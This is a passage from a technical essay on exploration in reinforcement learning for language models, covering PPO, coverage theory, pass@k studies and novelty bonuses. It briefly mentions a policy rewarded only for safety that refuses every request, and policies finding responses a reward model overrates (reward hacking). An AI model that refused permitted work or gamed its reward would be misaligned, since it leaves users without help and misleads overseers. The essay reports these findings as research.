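| Best possible, on average | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| Optimism (assume treasure until proved wrong) | at most 20 | at most 50 |
| Randomised values, on average | at most about 40 | at most about 100 |
| Random variation at each step | about 10^6 or more | about 10^15 or more |
| Seeking only immediate information | never | never |
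| No exploration | never | never |

A learner that doesn't explore never opens the chest, because treasure and bomb cancel out on average and the journey reduces its reward. A learner that seeks immediate information fails too. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, going right from there reveals nothing new at that step, so it stops going right. Optimism works because the learner acts as if the chest holds treasure, which makes the whole journey look worthwhile. Randomised values, which PR-LSVI also uses, work because the learner commits to one random guess about the chest for a whole episode, and in about half of the episodes it guesses treasure.

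### What PPO does before it finds a reward

PPO samples each action from the policy's current probabilities, so it belongs in the row for random variation at each step. In a simplified task without the costs or the bomb, the only reward is 1 for opening the chest. If the agent has not opened the chest in any episode of the batch and the value function predicts zero, every advantage is zero and so is the policy-gradient update. Rewarding every episode equally would not help. Without a value function, each sample would then push up the probability of the action taken, but these effects cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to one.

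The exact gradient, averaged over all possible episodes, is not quite zero. If the policy goes right with probability p at each step, its average reward is p^20, and the derivative with respect to the log-odds of any one choice is p^20 · (1 − p). At p = ½ this is about 0.0000005. With batches of 1,000 episodes, PPO would get no signal from this gradient in a typical batch and would need about 1,000 batches to open the chest once.

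Clipping only limits how far PPO moves in response to an advantage it has already measured, so it does not help PPO find the chest. It can slow learning after a success. With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.5 at each step, clipping removes the incentive to raise p above 0.6 in a single update. At p = 0.6, the probability of making all 20 moves is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000, so PPO would probably need many more batches to succeed a second time.

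The optional entropy bonus doesn't get the boat to the chest either. Even if it kept the policy uniform, the boat would need about a million episodes. The bonus depends only on the current probabilities, so an action the learner has tried a million times is encouraged as much as an equally likely action it has never tried. The bonus can stop a policy from settling too early, but it can't direct the policy towards what the learner hasn't explored.

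### What theorists have proved about policy gradients

Until about 2019, the usual guarantee for policy-gradient methods was only that they reach a point where the gradient is close to zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows when the policy at such a point is also good. A policy's shortfall from the best policy is an average of the advantages it is missing, weighted by how often the best policy visits each state. The gradient weights the same advantages by how often the current policy visits each state. A small gradient therefore implies a small shortfall only if the current policy often visits the states that the best policy visits.

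They measure this with a mismatch coefficient D. For each state, divide the fraction of time that the best policy spends there by the probability that a training episode starts there. D is the largest of these ratios. For a simple version of gradient ascent with exact gradients, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most of order

D² · S · A · H⁶ / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the effective length of an episode. If every episode of the boat problem starts in the top-left cell, D is infinite and the bound says nothing. If episodes start in random cells of the 20-by-20 grid, D is only about 20, because the best policy spends a twentieth of its time in each cell on the diagonal and each cell is the starting point of one episode in 400. Some episodes then start next to the chest. The policy learns the last move first, and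 the earlier moves become easier to learn in turn.

Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for this type of method. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues constructed a chain with four actions per state and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient and many higher derivatives shrink exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of about 600 states, their bound on the size of the gradient is below 10^(−71), even though the policy is far from optimal. An optimiser that stops when the gradient is small would stop immediately. Methods designed to explore can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

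The softmax, the standard way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, adds another difficulty by making the gradient small whenever the policy is nearly certain of its action, even if that action is wrong. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent still reaches the best policy eventually if episodes can start in every state, but they conjectured that it could take exponentially long. They obtained a polynomial rate by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Entropy is a much weaker safeguard because it changes by only a limited amount when the policy abandons an action. RLHF's KL penalty has the same limitation because it stays finite when the policy stops giving a response that the reference policy sometimes gives.

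The natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, avoids the coverage problem only when its advantages are exact. It multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of that action's advantage, so its updates don't shrink in states the policy rarely visits. With exact advantages, it needs at most 2H²/ε updates, whatever the value of D. In the boat problem without costs, the advantage of going right in the cell next to the chest is ½, so the policy there improves from the first update, even though the boat reaches that cell only once in about 524,000 episodes. But a real learner has to estimate that advantage from samples, which it can't do until the boat reaches the cell.

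### Versions of PPO that explore

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) addressed the missing information by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each action, larger where the learner has less data. Instead of clipping, their algorithm uses a KL penalty to keep each policy close to the previous one, as a variant of PPO does. They proved that its regret over T episodes of H steps grows at most as d · H² · √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe the transitions. They noted that earlier convergence proofs had assumed the environment was already well explored, and they believed theirs was the first provably efficient policy-optimisation algorithm that explores.

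As with PR-LSVI, the bound is very large. A table of 400 states and two actions needs 400² × 2 = 320,000 features. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret for 20-step episodes falls below its trivial limit only after about 40 trillion episodes, by which time pressing buttons at random would have opened the chest about 40 million times. The bound grows polynomially with the size of the grid, while the time for random search doubles with each extra step, so the guarantee is better than random search on grids with more than about 60 rows.

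Zhong and Zhang (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, still described the theoretical understanding of PPO as "deficient". They noted that nobody knew whether PPO or its optimistic variants could solve linear Markov decision processes, the setting of PR-LSVI. Their own optimistic variant has regret of order d^(3/4) · H² · T^(3/4). At this rate, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a √T rate. Both results also assume that the learner sees the full reward function after each episode, whereas in RLHF it sees one noisy choice between two responses.

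The size of the bonus is hard to get right. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) describes another algorithm, which keeps PPO's clipping and entropy bonus but replaces the estimated return with an optimistic one. According to the paper, adding a bonus to the reward at each step can be far too optimistic. For example, if each of 20 steps has an independent uncertainty of 0.1, adding them up gives 2, but the uncertainty of the total is only about 0.45. A learner that uses the larger figure keeps returning to states it has already explored enough.

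Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) instead designed an algorithm, *PC-PG*, that builds the good starting distribution the earlier theory requires. It keeps a collection of past policies, called a policy cover, that together reach as much of the environment as possible. In each round, it adds a bonus for states and actions that the cover rarely reaches, trains a new policy from starting points that the cover provides, and adds that policy to the cover. They proved that the number of samples it needs grows polynomially in tabular and linear problems. They list ordinary policy-gradient methods as needing a number that grows exponentially with the length of the episode when training always starts in one state.

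PC-PG builds on policy gradients because value-based methods such as Q-learning pass estimates back from state to state, so an error in one part of the environment can spread to others. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action yields ½, and the alternative leads into a large tree that the learner's features describe badly. PC-PG is guaranteed to find a policy worth nearly ½, while no such guarantee is known for value-based methods. This tolerance of poor features matters for language, where nobody has a small set of features that describes every response correctly.

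### Combination locks

Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues tested plain PPO on a problem designed to be hard to explore. The first action leads into one of two combination locks, and at every level of a lock nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end with no further reward. A correct action costs 1/H, where H is the length of the lock. The prize is 5 at the end of one lock and 2 at the end of the other. They compared plain PPO with PC-PG, which used PPO to train its policies, and with PPO plus random network distillation (RND), a common bonus for unfamiliar states. The success rates over 20 random seeds were:

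| Algorithm | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to the penalties on the correct path, from which it learns to head for a dead end. For a random policy in a lock of length 5, these penalties average about 0.02 per episode. The prize is worth at most 5, and the policy reaches it only once in 100,000 episodes, so it adds no more than 0.00005 per episode on average. At length 2, the average prize and penalty are much closer, and PPO succeeds every time.

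RND got the agent past the penalties, usually to the end of one lock. By then its policy was nearly deterministic and the agent no longer tried the other lock, so it found the larger reward only about half the time. PC-PG avoided this because its policy cover keeps old policies. A bonus for unfamiliar states is therefore not always enough, because the learner also has to keep policies that reach the places it has not finished exploring.

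The same team also tested PPO in mazes with no reward at all, where misleading penalties like those in the locks could not explain a failure to explore. PPO's gradient was zero there, and the share of the maze it visited hardly changed over 10 million steps. RND visited more of the maze, and PC-PG visited much more. In another test, a car received a reward of 100 for climbing a hill and a small penalty for using its engine, and PPO learned to keep the car still.

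These are small problems that the team chose because they require exploration. In the locks, PC-PG also had an advantage that no language model has. Its bonus used an exact code for the current lock, state and time step, which made new situations easy to detect. Almost every long piece of text is new in that sense, including most useless text.

### A whole response as one action

Single-turn RLHF is a contextual bandit if a whole response counts as one action. Osband and colleagues describe bandits as the special case of reinforcement learning in which actions have no delayed consequences. One response doesn't determine which responses the policy can try next, so there is no distant state to reach and, strictly speaking, no need for deep exploration. Wu and Sun call exploration "much easier" in this setting.

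However, the number of actions can be enormous. Suppose a response consists of 20 binary choices and only one combination gets a reward. As a bandit, the problem has 1,048,576 actions, and a uniformly random policy still finds the right one about once in a million attempts. Planning doesn't help either. The boat's learner could see which cell it had reached and knew where the chest was, so each episode brought it closer. Here, as in guessing a password, a wrong attempt rules out only itself. Without further information, even the best possible method needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

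Such a problem is manageable because similar responses get similar rewards. If the reward were a sum of 20 separate contributions, one for each choice, a learner could compare pairs of responses that differ in a single choice. Twenty comparisons would be enough if people always preferred the better response. If their preferences were noisy, the learner would have to repeat each comparison. The regret bounds for linear rewards rely on this kind of structure, and reward models are trained to capture it. In the bandit view, exploration therefore means choosing responses whose comparison will improve predictions about many others, and PPO has no mechanism for choosing responses this way.

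### A response as a series of tokens

The same task can also be written as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action adds a token. The transitions are known and deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. A learner never has to discover where each action leads, which was most of the difficulty in the boat problem. It can also return to any earlier state without risk by restarting from the same partial response.

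This comes close to what theorists call a simulator. Chen and colleagues note that a learner effectively has no need to explore if it can sample from any state and action at will. But nobody can sample from each of the roughly 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, which limits how far their point applies here. The simulator is also incomplete, because it can produce any text but new judgements of those texts have to come from people.

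Restarting from partial responses could reduce the mismatch coefficient D. In the password problem, a learner that starts with the first 19 correct choices needs about two random attempts to find the last. It can then start with 18 correct choices, then 17, and solve the whole problem in about 40 attempts. But someone must already have a good response to take the partial ones from. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues point out more generally that keeping D small requires a starting distribution built with knowledge of the best policy.

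In the token view, actions still have delayed consequences, because the score usually arrives only at the end. An unusual opening to an essay or a proof may earn a high score only if many later sentences develop it well. If the policy tries the opening once and continues badly, the low score counts against the opening too. PPO's value function can help assign credit once some good continuations have appeared in the samples, but it doesn't make PPO produce them. Treating the response as one action instead of many tokens doesn't change how likely PPO is to sample them, because a response has the same probability under the policy in both views.

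In the basic pipeline, the reward model is fixed and can score any response without a person, so finding high-scoring responses is a search problem, separate from learning what people want. A better search may even do harm by finding a response that the reward model overrates. Exploration, however deep, reduces uncertainty about human preferences only if people judge some of the responses it finds.

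### Conversations and tools

In a conversation with several turns, the next state depends on what the user writes back. The transition probabilities are unknown, and a conversation with a real user can't be restarted from the same point to try a different question. A clarifying question gives the user nothing useful at that turn. It helps only later, if the user answers and the policy uses the answer well. Someone who compares single replies may well prefer an immediate guess. Even if the comparison covers whole conversations, a policy that rarely asks questions, and handles the answers badly when it does, has little chance of learning that asking can help.

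Tasks for agents with tools resemble the combination lock even more closely. To fix a fault in a program, an agent may have to find the right file, reproduce the fault, read the error message, change the code and run the tests. If ten decisions must all be right and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, it succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file or sending an email, may be irreversible, like entering a dead end in the lock. Developers can restore a copy of a software environment after each attempt, which gives them something like a simulator, but they can't do this with a live website or another person's inbox.

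Developers may penalize an agent for using time, tokens or tool calls to keep it efficient, which resembles the penalties in the lock experiment. If success is rare at the start of training, these penalties can outweigh the average reward from success, and PPO may learn to give up early, as it learned to leave the car at the bottom of the hill. Rewards for intermediate progress can offset the penalties, but they can also cause the policy to converge on partial success, as in the experiment with two constraints by Shang and colleagues.

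How often PPO runs into this problem depends heavily on the policy it starts from. If a task requires 20 correct decisions and the policy gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per decision, it succeeds about 12% of the time, which gives PPO plenty of successes to learn from.

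## Does starting from a pretrained model remove the need for deep exploration?

A learner in the boat problem starts by pressing buttons at random, but a language model starts RLHF after learning to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, including proofs, programs and essays. People had already done the exploring and written down what worked. On this argument, reinforcement learning doesn't need deep exploration because it only has to make good responses more frequent.

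How far the argument goes depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. Suppose training samples eight attempts at each problem, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right:

| Solution | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each right 50% of the time | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 20 steps, each right 90% of the time | 1 in 8 | 65% |
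| 200 steps, each right 90% of the time | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 180 million |
| 19 steps at 90% and one at 0.01% | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 9,300 |

A pretrained model that picks the correct step 90% of the time can easily find a 20-step solution by repeated sampling, but it will almost never find a 200-step one. Even a 20-step solution can be hard to find if one step is unfamiliar, because the model may rarely pick that step.

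Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, GRPO gets no signal from a group with no right answers, just as PPO learns nothing from episodes that never reach the chest.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes training needs. Small language models were trained from scratch on a puzzle in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned that action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed, and a run with about 35 such groups had even odds. If the same number applied to the table, the 20-step problem would need about 54 groups at a 90% success rate per step and about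 4.6 million at 50%. The threshold changed with the learning rate and model size, so 35 is not a general constant.

### Coverage as a computing cost

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved theorems that formalize the argument about pretraining. They count the responses the learner has to generate separately from those it sends for judgement, which is expensive.

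They study policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η · θ·φ(x, y)),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights. This describes a language model in which only the last layer can change. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy π⋆ has this form.

The learner can only sample responses, not list them all or look up their features. A weak sampling oracle lets it draw responses from the reference policy π₀ and see their features, while a strong one lets it draw from π_θ for any θ it chooses. The number of draws is a proxy for computing time.

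The coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value of π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

A small C means good coverage. When responses are either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), the exact solution multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor. If the penalty is weak, that factor is about 1/p, where p is the reference policy's chance of being right. C is then roughly the number of attempts the reference policy needs for one success, which is about a million in the first row of the table and 8 in the second.

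C also depends on the penalty, because it cannot exceed e^(η · R), where R is the range of rewards. At η = 5 and R = 1, the limit is 148 even in the first row. Coverage looks good there only because π⋆ itself would give the right answer just once in about 7,000 attempts.

Online DPO is a version of DPO that repeatedly samples two responses from its current policy and collects feedback on them. Foster and colleagues note that the feedback it needs grows only polynomially with C in this setting. That supports the argument about pretraining, because ordinary sampling is enough when C is small. When C is large, Online DPO can need feedback at least proportional to C or e^(η · R), whichever is smaller. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, needs only about d²/ε² judgements whatever the value of C, but its loss is hard to minimise.

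### Why poor coverage costs computing time

Deliberate exploration can therefore remove C from the number of judgements. Foster and colleagues prove that it can't always remove C from the computing time. With rewards in a range of 1, there are problems on which any algorithm must either ask about at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples at least proportional to

min(e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C).

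Their construction has one prompt. The reference policy nearly always gives a useless response and very rarely gives a hidden good one. The good response's features point in an unknown direction, and every other response's features are zero, so trying other responses reveals nothing about that direction. The learner can either guess directions θ until π_θ makes the hidden response likely, which takes exponentially many guesses in high dimensions, or sample from the reference policy about C times until the response turns up.

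For realistic sizes, the bound is weaker than it looks. With 4,096 features and ignoring constants, it peaks at about 3,000 (at η = 16) and is about 2 at InstructGPT's η = 50. This weakness seems to come from the proof. In the construction with η = 50, choosing directions at random would make the hidden response only about 1.4 times as easy to find as it is by sampling from the reference policy.

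### Exploring with the base model

Foster and colleagues also designed a two-phase algorithm, SpannerSampling. Its computing time grows in proportion to C, but the number of judgements it uses doesn't depend on C.

In the first phase, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It collects rewards for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' feature lists points in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly tested. Since d features allow only a limited number of such directions, the number of judged pairs stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws. The judged pairs form the "spanner".

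In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward to all the judgements so far and uses it to explore. For each new prompt, it draws one response from the reference policy π₀ as an opponent. It then draws more responses from π₀ and accepts each with a probability proportional to e^(η · estimated reward), which turns samples from π₀ into samples from an improved policy. If a response differs from the opponent in a direction the spanner doesn't cover, the algorithm sets its estimated advantage to zero. Without this rule, a badly estimated reward could favor responses so rare that the algorithm would almost never accept one. The algorithm then gets a judgement comparing the accepted response with its opponent.

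To come within ε of the best regularised policy, SpannerSampling needs about

R² · d² · η / min(ε, 1/η) judgements,

ignoring logarithms, and about C · R² · η² times the square of that number in samples. With 100 features, R = 1, η = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is a million judgements and C × 10^14 samples. The finished policy is expensive too, since each response it gives costs about C draws from the reference policy. With human comparisons in place of numerical rewards, the number of judgements gains another factor that is exponential in R, as in the older regret bounds.

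### What changing the training loss can't do

Most practical proposals for exploration change the training loss, as XPO does, and then sample from the trained policy. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it sends for judgement comes from some π_θ in the class. Assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no proper algorithm can keep both the number of judgements and the computing time polynomial on all problems, even if the time may grow as a power of e^η.

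In the hard problems, each response stands for a clause in a logical formula, and θ stands for an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ puts nearly all its probability on a response that carries no information. An efficient proper algorithm would therefore have to solve a logic problem that is hard if the conjecture is true. SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty because it filters the reference policy's responses instead of sampling from some π_θ.

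The theorem rules out an efficient general version of XPO, but it concerns the worst case and policies with only one trainable layer. Foster and colleagues leave open whether training every layer could produce policies that explore better.

C can also overstate the difficulty, because it treats the whole response as a single action. Token-level coverage compares the two policies' probabilities one token at a time. For 20 binary choices at 50% each, C is about a million, but the token-level coefficient is 2. Foster and colleagues designed a second algorithm whose computing time depends on the token-level coefficient. It works backwards from the last token and restarts from partial responses. It requires the best policy to adjust each token's probability through a weighted sum of known features, which a linear reward does not guarantee. Roughly, the features of a partial response have to indicate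 whether it is on the right track, which ordinary features wouldn't do in the password problem.

### Can the base model already do it?

For right-or-wrong tasks, researchers can estimate coverage with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability s per attempt solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. If reinforcement learning only makes the pretrained model's existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k unchanged when k is large. If it finds new solutions, the trained model should have a higher pass@k than the pretrained model even when k is large.

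Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. They compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of mathematics problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem on some sets. They also tested programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

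The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. In every case the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so all six were far from making full use of what the base model could do. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model at every k.

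One objection is that a model can guess the correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer as a success only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that trained models then have an advantage at every k. However, guessing can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would have to pass every unit test. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 such questions that the base model answered correctly, at least one response had sound reasoning.

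### Longer training

Perhaps the training runs were too short. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL, a method designed for long training. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and periodically resets the reference policy so that the policy can keep moving. They also tested models from other projects. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles, and recorded which questions each model ever solved:

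| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although most kept nearly everything. Training typically made models more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base model also solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised the single-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% of the problems and ProRL only 30%.

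On three kinds of puzzle, including another graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL did outperform its base model, even at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have had less left to discover in mathematics.

Some gains and losses are luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in 8,192. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) illustrates this with eight attempts at each physics problem: the base model solved 85% of the problems the trained model solved, and the trained model solved 83% of those the base model solved. In two-thirds of the cases where only one model succeeded, the other had left at least one attempt unfinished. But luck should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it can't easily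 explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

### Rewarding novelty

A more direct remedy is to pay the policy for trying something different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, took the idea from the theory of linear bandits and from SpannerSampling. They represent each response by a vector h, the average of the model's internal activations over its tokens, and add to its reward a multiple of

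hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group of responses.

Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The bonus is large when few responses in the group resemble this one. Suppose seven of eight attempts use algebra and one uses geometry. Let λ = 1, and let perpendicular vectors of length 1 represent the two approaches. The geometry attempt then gets a bonus of 1/2, and each algebra attempt gets 1/8. If all eight fail, plain GRPO learns nothing, but the bonus still makes geometry more likely next time.

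They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks and on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, with k up to 256. At large k, the model trained with plain GRPO did worse than the starting model, while the model trained with the bonus matched or beat it, though with slightly lower performance at low k. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to solve as many problems as the GRPO model solved in 256. Its responses were also less likely under the base model, so training had done more than reinforce the base model's usual responses.

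This bonus is still much simpler than the deep exploration described in the previous section, because it compares a response only with others in the same batch and keeps no record of what the policy tried earlier. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes novelty relative to all of training, which improves pass@1, from variety within a batch, which improves pass@k but may not produce responses that are new to training. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied responses from a large pool, it helped strong models but could hurt weak ones. It also failed with high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text counts as novel even though it is useless.

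Other bonuses have given gains over standard training at smaller k. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward for variety among whole responses, which it calls deep exploration. The reward raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 by 6.7 points, or two questions out of 30. *ExTra* (2026) combines a reward for novel correct solutions with a way of regenerating attempts. With Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 73.2% pass@16 on six benchmarks, compared with 66.4% for GRPO. Both gains are over other trained models at modest k, so the methods could be keeping solutions that standard training would have lost rather than finding ones the base model never could.

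### Help from outside

The largest reported gains over base models come from methods that give the learner extra information. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher and then ran GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The ideas came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning made the model use them more reliably.

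Rewards for intermediate steps can do something similar. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a behaviour with a starting probability of about 0.5% did not emerge when the model got a reward only for complete success. With accurate rewards for intermediate steps, its frequency rose to nearly 50%. But someone has to know which steps deserve a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes tests of two methods that instead estimate the value of each step from the model's own attempts. On a path-finding task that the base model never solved, both methods failed because every estimate was zero. Two other methods also failed. All four succeeded on a version that the base model initially solved about 20% of the time.

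### Tasks with several turns

Agents that act over several turns show a different pattern. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for both PPO and GRPO, across several model families, and on tasks that included a grid game and multi-turn programming.

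Such gains need not involve any new skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 70% to 90%. The base model completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model is almost certain to succeed at least once. Measured by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, although the base model could already perform every step. It is reasonable to say either that training added an ability or that it made existing skills more reliable. Measuring pass@k at any finite k can't settle which description is right, because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

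A novelty bonus did not help in the one agent study that isolates its effect. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that searches for documents to answer questions. When trained with a bonus for retrieving sets of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found, the agent solved four problems that the base model did not, but failed three that the base model solved. Rewarding only correct answers gave a larger net gain. The base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for the bonus to add.

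### What this means for human feedback

Almost all of these experiments use rewards that a program can check. This helps isolate exploration, since a failure to improve can't come from a faulty reward model, but the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF. A learned reward model rarely gives eight responses exactly the same score, so the policy nearly always gets some signal. Chatbot users also don't usually draw 256 responses and keep the one that passes a test, so for them a more reliable first response may be worth losing some rare ones.

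With a learned reward, a novelty bonus also makes the policy more likely to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Tuyls and colleagues list exploring without verifiable rewards, while avoiding reward hacking, as an open problem.

### Reason for success or limit on discovery?

Good coverage is probably the main reason PPO works as well as it does on language models. Ordinary sampling is enough when C is small, and a model already trained on human demonstrations will usually write a decent reply to an everyday request within a few attempts. The case for deep exploration is therefore weak in single-turn RLHF on such requests.

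Coverage also limits what PPO finds, but the limit depends on the number of samples and can change during training, because mastering easier problems may make the steps of harder ones more likely. The results for agents and the three puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead are hard to explain if the base model sets a permanent ceiling. Still, ordinary training has rarely taken models far beyond the base model's coverage in mathematics. The published comparisons involve open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger training runs.

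Losing solutions that the base model had already found is a separate problem from finding new ones. It calls for a way to keep those solutions, such as PC-PG's collection of past policies, rather than a better search. RLHF's KL penalty holds the policy near the base model and needs fewer resources than such a collection, but a small KL penalty did not help when Yue and colleagues added it to GRPO. Pass@1 hardly changed, and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

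## Does the KL penalty make deliberate exploration unnecessary?

The best policy in the boat problem makes the same 20 moves every time, and a learner that never tries them learns nothing about the chest. Under RLHF's KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy might write, so a learner that aims for it keeps trying varied responses even without a bonus for uncertainty. How much exploration this provides depends on the strength of the penalty. Greedy sampling collects feedback on responses from the policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate. When the penalty is strong, this method can have better guarantees than deliberate exploration, but at a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, those guarantees are too loose to be informative.

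### A theory of the objective that practitioners use

Wei Xiong and colleagues put the KL penalty at the centre of their theory in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Most earlier analyses used reward alone, which Xiong and colleagues consider the wrong target for a chatbot. For example, a policy that maximises only a reward for safety tends to refuse every request.

They also argued that the standard pipelines, PPO with a fixed reward model and DPO, lack strategic exploration. To reach the best policy, these methods need comparisons that cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which no finite dataset does.

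Their analysis assumes the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a fixed dataset, they use pessimism, as Zhu and colleagues did, and compare two ways of applying it. The first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the reward of each response, so a laboratory can run ordinary PPO on the reduced rewards. The second subtracts a single margin for the whole policy, which is harder to optimise but gives a tighter bound. If the learner measures uncertainty relative to the reference policy, the second method also guarantees, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the reference, however poor the data.

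In online learning, two policies write the responses in each batch. The main policy is the best one for the current reward estimate. The algorithm chooses the other, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, to make the comparisons informative. The enhancer's responses differ from the main policy's in the directions that past comparisons have tested least, within a limit on the KL divergence between the two policies. Only the main policy counts toward regret, so the enhancer's responses can be worse. In the hybrid setting, the learner starts with an existing dataset. If that dataset already covers the responses that matter, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer and the learner needs no deliberate exploration.

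By this point, the penalty had changed the target but not yet how quickly the method learned. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the data requirement of this online method as d²/ε², so halving the error still takes four times as many comparisons.

### Optimism through the training loss

Searching for an enhancer is impractical for a language model. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) and XPO, which the previous section mentioned, build the exploration into the fitting of the reward instead. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe both within one framework. In each round, VPO samples two responses from the current policy and gets a comparison. It then chooses the reward function r that maximises

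log-likelihood of all comparisons so far + α · (J⋆(r) − average of r under π_c).

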